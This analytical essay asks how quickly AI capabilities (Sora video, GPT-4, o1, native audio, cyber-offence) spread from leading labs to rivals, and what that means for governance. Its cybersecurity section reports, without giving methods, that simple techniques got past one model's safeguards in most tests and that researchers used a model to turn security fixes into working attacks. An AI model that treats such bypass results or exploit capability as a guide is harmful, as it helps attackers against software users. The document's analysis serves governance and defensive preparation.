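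Accounts from anonymous sources largely agree on why OpenAI closed Sora. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI wanted to free chips for a new model, code-named Spud, that would run its coding and business products. Tangermann, in *Slopped Out*, stresses that, on this account, neither Sora's running costs nor the copyright disputes were the deciding factor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* adds that OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models and that competition from Anthropic was a major factor in the decision.

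Sora's daily users also fell, from a peak of about one million to fewer than 500,000. This decline lost OpenAI a deal with Disney. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before any money changed hands.

### What Sora cost to run

Published estimates of Sora's costs differ by a factor of 15. *The Wall Street Journal* put the loss at about $1 million a day, based on one unnamed person, according to the passage quoted by Kotaku. Forbes had earlier estimated a cost of about $15 million a day. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* cites an analyst's figure of $1.30 for a ten-second clip and notes that the daily estimate depends on several uncertain inputs.

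The lower figure is easier to reconcile with the number of users. If a million people had each made five clips a day at $1.30 per clip, the cost would have been $6.5 million a day. The Forbes estimate implies that they each made more than eleven. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives a free daily limit of roughly five clips, though OpenAI may have allowed more in the app's first weeks. With 500,000 users, a loss of $1 million a day is $2 per user, or about the cost of one and a half clips.

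The two figures also measure different things, since a loss is costs minus revenue. Both suggest the product was unprofitable, and Bill Peebles called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025.

But OpenAI could have afforded a loss of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 4% of the $9 billion it expected to spend on research computing in 2025. This supports OpenAI's explanation. When a company has a fixed number of chips, each one it uses for video is unavailable for coding. If coding earned more per chip, moving Sora's chips to coding would have made sense even if Sora had been profitable.

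### Whether OpenAI could have kept its lead

The closure came too late to explain why OpenAI lost its lead. Rivals had shown comparable models by June 2024, almost two years earlier. By January 2025, Kling and MiniMax's Hailuo had more web traffic than Sora, according to Synced. If OpenAI failed to defend its lead, it must have done so in 2024.

OpenAI gave rivals an opportunity that year by keeping Sora closed to the public until December. An earlier release would have brought in customers, but it could not have stopped Google and Runway from finishing models they were already developing. It would also have let rivals study many more of Sora's outputs. To stay ahead on quality, OpenAI would have needed a clearly better model within three or four months.

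OpenAI had a lead in video to defend, but it took about 19 months to go from the Sora preview to Sora 2. It took almost as long, 18 months, to go from GPT-4 to o1-preview, so the release dates alone don't show that it neglected video. However, it released improved language models in that time, while its only new video model between the two Sora releases was Sora Turbo.

Sora 2 is better evidence of how hard the lead was to regain. OpenAI supported the new model with a social app and a planned partnership with Disney, but its best version was well behind Seedance 2.0 in Arena's votes. Sora 2 ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard around the time OpenAI announced the closure. More chips might have produced a better result, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many the Sora team had.

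So OpenAI probably could not have kept its original lead much longer than it did, and by 2026 it no longer thought that trying to regain the lead was worth the chips required. A company can charge more while it has no rivals, so a lead is less worth defending if others can match it quickly.

Prices in 2026 give mixed support for this. In November Google launched a new video model that topped Arena's rankings and cut the price by about 30%, which is what strong competition should produce. But the day after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, ByteDance's video service Jimeng raised the price of a 15-second clip from 45 to 120 credits, according to 胡. Jimeng was probably short of chips too, since it soon began charging extra for faster service.

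Kuaishou made the opposite choice from OpenAI, largely because it had no leading language model to use the chips on and its older businesses were shrinking. Google and xAI have kept developing both video and language models. Video therefore still had value, but OpenAI considered language models a better use of its chips.

OpenAI may still get some value from Sora. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to bring the model back through another company. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up founded by Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The start-up would adapt Sora for film-makers, and OpenAI would receive shares in return.

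The founders had already planned to train their own video models, as The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported in September. Getting Sora would save them some of that work. The two sides had not decided whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it does, OpenAI will be giving a likely competitor the kind of model that its other rivals had to build themselves.

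## What makes an AI capability hard to keep exclusive

If the five premises explain why Sora's abilities spread quickly, they should also explain how quickly other capabilities spread. They do for GPT-4 but not for o1. The speed seems to depend more on how much a rival has to add to what it already has, and on how many attempts it can make at the missing part.

### Exclusive, first, best and profitable

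A capability is exclusive when only one organisation can offer it. A company can lose exclusivity within a few weeks and still remain the best long afterwards. In April 2026, for example, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was far ahead in Arena's video votes, but customers could buy video generation from many other companies.

Keeping a capability exclusive is also different from profiting from it. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* gives the example of the British company EMI, which introduced the CAT scanner, a machine that makes cross-sectional images of the body, to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market leadership within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. By contrast, IBM's personal computer, introduced in 1981, was a great success even though neither its design nor its parts were advanced.

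OpenAI was first with Sora and had the best public results for about three months, but it earned nothing from Sora in that time.

### What economists found about imitation

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined the cost of copying 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators spent on average about 65% as much money as the innovator and took about 70% as long, according to the summary in *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield, 1984). The cost covered everything from research to the start of manufacturing and marketing, and the time ran from the start of the imitator's own research to the launch of its product.

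Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 products with usable figures, and competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

The 70% figure gives a rough check on which companies were imitating Sora. Two of Sora's lead developers had worked on it for a year before the preview, so a typical imitator starting then would have needed a little over eight months. Meta took almost eight. Google took three, and Kuaishou and Runway took about four, which suggests that they had started before the preview. This is weak evidence, because an average for chemicals and machinery may not fit AI and the year of work had produced only a preview, but it is consistent with what these companies had published before February 2024.

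Copying also requires knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, absorb it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows, and that firms acquire much of it as a by-product of their own research. One study they cite found that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal.

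Public information was more useful to companies that already had relevant expertise. Anyone could read OpenAI's report on Sora, but a company with a video team could act on it sooner. DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, so it was well placed to understand OpenAI's brief description of o1.

Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may be unable to catch up later. Open weights make this less of a problem in AI, because a newcomer can start from another company's model, as the developer of Open-Sora 2.0 did.

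Teece mainly asks who profits once copying is easy. He calls protection "tight" when law or secrecy keeps imitators out, as with the formula for Coca-Cola, and "loose" when neither can, as with a mathematical algorithm. Under loose protection, profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell the product, such as factories and distribution. These assets matter most after the industry has settled on a dominant design, because companies then compete on price and scale.

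Video generation fits this description fairly well. Most developers settled on the diffusion transformer, and the scarce assets became chips and access to customers. Google, ByteDance, Kuaishou and OpenAI had both, but OpenAI chose to use its chips for language models. Teece's theory is therefore more useful for explaining who stayed in the market than for explaining the four-month lag.

### Cheaper training helps the leader too

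The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a company spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into a number of operations, and f_a converts those operations into the model's performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Together they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

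As the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, more companies can afford it (the access effect), and every company, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). A capability can therefore spread to many companies while the biggest spender stays ahead by moving on to the next one.

The access effect is too slow to explain the short lags. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. At that rate, the requirement falls by only about a quarter in four months, which would hardly have changed who could match Sora or o1.

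It fits the later spread of GPT-4's abilities better. A sixfold saving in compute would take about 23 months at the same rate, and DeepSeek's V3, which used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, came out 21 months after GPT-4. The close agreement is partly luck, because the rate comes from image recognition and GPT-4's compute is uncertain.

The leader's advantage can also shrink when performance reaches a ceiling, where a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company gains little by improving on that. At least six firms are close together in Arena's text votes, so everyday chat may be approaching a ceiling too. One company is well ahead in front-end development, so that capability isn't approaching one.

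### Scoring Sora, GPT-4 and o1

The five premises become these questions about any new capability:

1. Compute: can a company with about 1,000 leading chips train a comparable model within a few months?
2. Method: do published papers describe how to build it?
3. Data: can a new company get suitable training data?
4. Evaluation: could a somewhat weaker model pass the usual test?
5. Entrants: are many funded companies in a position to try?

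A "yes" should mean faster spread. The table counts "yes" as one point and "partly" as half a point.

| Question | Sora | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | yes, for followers | no | no, if the base model counts |
| Method | yes | partly: the design but not the engineering | no |
| Data | yes | partly: enough text, but unclear how to select it | partly: many problems with known answers, but no access to o1's reasoning |
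| Evaluation | yes | no | no |
| Entrants | yes | no | yes |
| Score out of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Catch-up lag | 3 to 4 months | 12 months | 2.5 to 8.5 months, depending on the test |

Some of these answers are debatable. Sora itself may have taken as much compute as GPT-4, and a stricter scorer might give it only half a point for method because OpenAI withheld so many details. Neither would change the order.

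The scheme correctly predicts that Sora's abilities would spread faster than GPT-4's. But it gives o1 almost the same score as GPT-4, which implies that OpenAI should have had o1's abilities to itself for most of a year, and rivals matched o1 much sooner than they matched GPT-4.

### Why o1 spread anyway

Three things could explain why o1's capabilities did not stay exclusive to OpenAI: several rivals already had strong base models, the added training was cheap, and a computer could check the answers.

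Checkable answers help a company catch up by quickly showing whether an idea works. They also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek's method for R1. A strict test makes it harder for a rival to look equal, but if a computer can mark the test, the rival can also train on it. The evaluation premise accounts only for the first effect. Still, checkable answers can't be essential for rapid spread, since Sora's followers had none.

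The other two features work only in combination. A base model is little help if the next step costs as much as the base did, and a cheap step is useless to a company with nothing to apply it to. Together they determine the cost of one attempt at the missing part. Catching up then costs roughly:

cost of one attempt × number of attempts needed

When a company keeps its methods secret, competitors need more attempts to reproduce a capability. The table compares the training cost of one attempt with that of ten. It uses a rate of $2 per chip-hour, except for R1, whose cost DeepSeek reported.

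| | Sora | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the strongest rivals had | image models and short-clip video models | weaker language models | language models of about GPT-4's quality |
| One attempt | up to $4.4 million (Movie Gen) | about $28 million | about $0.3 million (R1) |
| Ten attempts | up to $44 million | about $280 million | about $3 million |

On these figures, ten attempts at o1's missing step would have cost less than one attempt at matching Sora. Luma could not have afforded ten attempts at matching Sora, which would have used up all of the $43 million it raised in January 2024. That may be why published methods mattered much more for matching Sora than for matching o1.

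Rivals also benefit from knowing that a working method can be found, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls a "four minute mile" effect. The article mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, rivals spent most of the delay before their own public releases turning a working method into a product.

The article's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of the design. They trained it on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, so each attempt took little compute. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

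Like o1, AlphaFold 2 was strictly tested and cheap to try to reproduce, and its method was secret. It therefore supports the revised explanation, although the academics were still well short of matching it when Google DeepMind published the method.

Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to keep a company at the frontier. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would improve in the meantime. Leaders can also copy their followers. Epoch AI concludes that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't keep up overall. Such a company could still match one particular capability within months.

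### Native audio after Veo 3

Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025. It was the first widely used video model with native audio, meaning it generated speech and sound effects together with the picture. Users of earlier models usually had to add sound separately.

Alibaba's Wan 2.5 and OpenAI's Sora 2 offered native audio in late September 2025, a little over four months later. Kuaishou and ByteDance followed in December with Kling 2.6 and Seedance 1.5 Pro. By a looser standard, the lag was under three months, because xAI's Grok Imagine was already adding sound to short animated images in August.

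The revised explanation predicts a short lag here because all these companies already had a good video model and the added step was affordable. For example, the audio-visual model trained on 160 H100s for four weeks would have cost about $215,000 to train at $2 per chip-hour. Meta's Movie Gen report had also described a model that made sound effects and music for finished videos seven months before Veo 3.

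But the original five questions also predict that native audio would spread quickly, because viewers judged the results, videos with sound were plentiful, and many funded companies were in the market. Native audio therefore shows that four months wasn't unique to Sora, but it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. The dates also show only when each company offered the feature, and its speech may not have sounded as natural as Veo 3's until later.

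### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a harder test, because some leading developers restrict access and have good reason to keep their methods secret. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months in general.

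The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.
- In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

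The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with the figure from the shorter tasks. It also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, but in its full assessment it found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

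Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a test of building attacks from real vulnerabilities.

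The revised explanation predicts this pattern. Z.ai had a strong base model, added a further stage of training, and worked in a field where a computer can often check the result, since an attack either works or fails. Z.ai's statement leaves out an important figure, the cost of the extra training, which may have been far higher than for R1.

Researchers see the same pattern outside cybersecurity. Shayne Longpre of MIT told Fast Company Middle East that the gap between closed and open-weight models is shrinking because so much progress now comes from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

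The six-to-seven-month lag could be counted from either of two dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months ago. If "today" is 23 October, the date of their article, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from late March to late April and was only four or five months behind when Z.ai announced it in August. If the lag is counted from the announcement, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from early in the year. AISI's range of four to seven months covers both readings.

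Lags also differ between abilities. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The lag in cybersecurity is therefore not unusually long, and the general figure of four months is a poor guide to the lag for any single ability.

### Models that a lab restricts or keeps to itself

A company can try to keep a capability exclusive by limiting who can use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. The company gave trusted defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

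Anthropic's aim was to give defenders a head start. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models of this kind had "now arrived" elsewhere. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in how safe GLM-5.3 appears, but AISI also met few obstacles when it tested earlier open-weight models.

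Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but this did not give it five months of exclusivity. Two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen both came in April, one in Mythos Preview and the other in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two companies must have been working in parallel, and limiting access to one company's model does not slow the other company.

Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3 at first, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying the release of the weights to finish its safety work. The delay lasted six weeks at most. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access.

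Governments can also restrict access, but customers may have alternatives. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The restriction didn't cause the release, since training a model takes longer than a day, but it made an open-weight alternative more attractive.

A company that doesn't release a model at all can keep more from its rivals, but it gives up the revenue a release would bring. Rivals have no outputs to train on, and if the company also says nothing about the model, they don't learn that the capability is possible. The company can still use the model in its own research, which Epoch AI expects to become a larger advantage in the next few years.

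This kind of secrecy makes the evidence on lags less representative. Every case discussed so far began with a company showing or announcing something. Capabilities that companies keep secret may stay exclusive for much longer, and outsiders wouldn't know when to start measuring the lag.

### Sora without the report, GPT-4 at a tenth of the compute

If OpenAI had finished Sora in February 2024 and told nobody, Google and Runway would probably still have shown their new models at about the same time, and the public would have regarded Google as the first mover. OpenAI's exclusivity would have lasted about as long as it did, or slightly longer if Sora's actual preview made Google hurry.

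The larger effect would have been on companies that started or expanded their video projects after seeing Sora. Without the preview, they would have had less reason to spend millions of dollars on a large model until Veo appeared. Competing models might have reached the market a few months later than they did.

Withholding only the technical report would probably have made less difference, because rivals would still have had the clips and the older papers. They would have lost some time on details such as captioning, but they had to work out most of these themselves anyway.

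In the second experiment, training GPT-4 takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁵. A company with 1,000 H100s could train it in about two months instead of 19, for roughly $3 million. How widely the capability spreads then depends on which companies know how to train the model with less compute.

If only OpenAI knows how to reduce the compute needed, rivals still need the original amount and take about as long as they actually did. OpenAI could also run ten experiments with the compute that one used to require, which might extend its lead.

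If everyone knows, many more companies can try, and a failed run is no longer a disaster. The lag would probably fall well below a year. It might not fall to four months, because a shortage of chips probably wasn't what held Google back in 2023. A likelier obstacle was the engineering of very large training runs, which would be easier at a tenth of the scale but would still be an obstacle.

If GPT-4 had needed only a tenth of the compute, OpenAI would have been unlikely to stop there. It had the money for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could have used all of it to train a better model. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. GPT-4's abilities would have spread sooner, but OpenAI might have had exclusive use of better ones.

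### How long a lead gives society to prepare

Writers on AI governance care about these lags because some capabilities are dangerous. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users the "critical period". AISI describes the open-weight lag in cybersecurity as "preparation time" for defenders.

Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. They therefore recommend that governments require these developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find. Society can then use the critical period to build defences, or to control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. They also advise against publishing the weights of advanced models, because this ends the critical period at once.

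R1 shows a limit of oversight based on compute. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have seen the base models but could easily have missed the $294,000 of further training that turned one of them into a rival to o1. Such oversight works best for capabilities like GPT-4's, which spread slowly even without it.

Estimates of how long a lead lasts vary. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure hacking, so this doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, but Z.ai's announcement in August suggests that the gap was closer to six months than 12.

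The lead may also be getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of language models. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But if that era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time is six months, less than a third shorter than for o1-preview.

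scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two gaps between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published lags are backward-looking, but a planner needs the forward-looking gap to estimate preparation time. The two are equal only if the follower advances from its present level to the leader's as fast as the leader did.

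Whether defenders have enough time depends on the type of defence. In cybersecurity, they can use the same models to find flaws first, but users are safe only after they install the fix. Attackers can exploit that delay. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

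Another serious objection to drawing any of these lessons from Sora, GPT-4 and o1 is that three cases can't separate five causes. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the three launches cover only three. Sora and GPT-4 differ on every question, so any one of the five causes could explain why they spread at different speeds.

The abilities of o1 spread quickly without a published method or a loose test, so rapid spread requires neither. But this single case can't show how much either contributed to the spread of Sora's abilities.

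The revised explanation has a weakness too, because it was chosen to fit o1. AlphaFold 2, native audio and cybersecurity are consistent with it, but their outcomes were already known, and several companies appear in more than one case. A fairer test would start on the day a new capability launches. Forecasters would write down what each rival lacks, how much one attempt would cost and how long the first success should take, then compare those predictions with what happens.

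Governments can't wait until enough of these forecasts can be checked before they prepare for dangerous capabilities. Of the cases here, only GPT-4 gave its developer a lead of about a year on the usual measures. A defense plan that takes a year to work would have been too late for Mythos Preview's new cyber capability.
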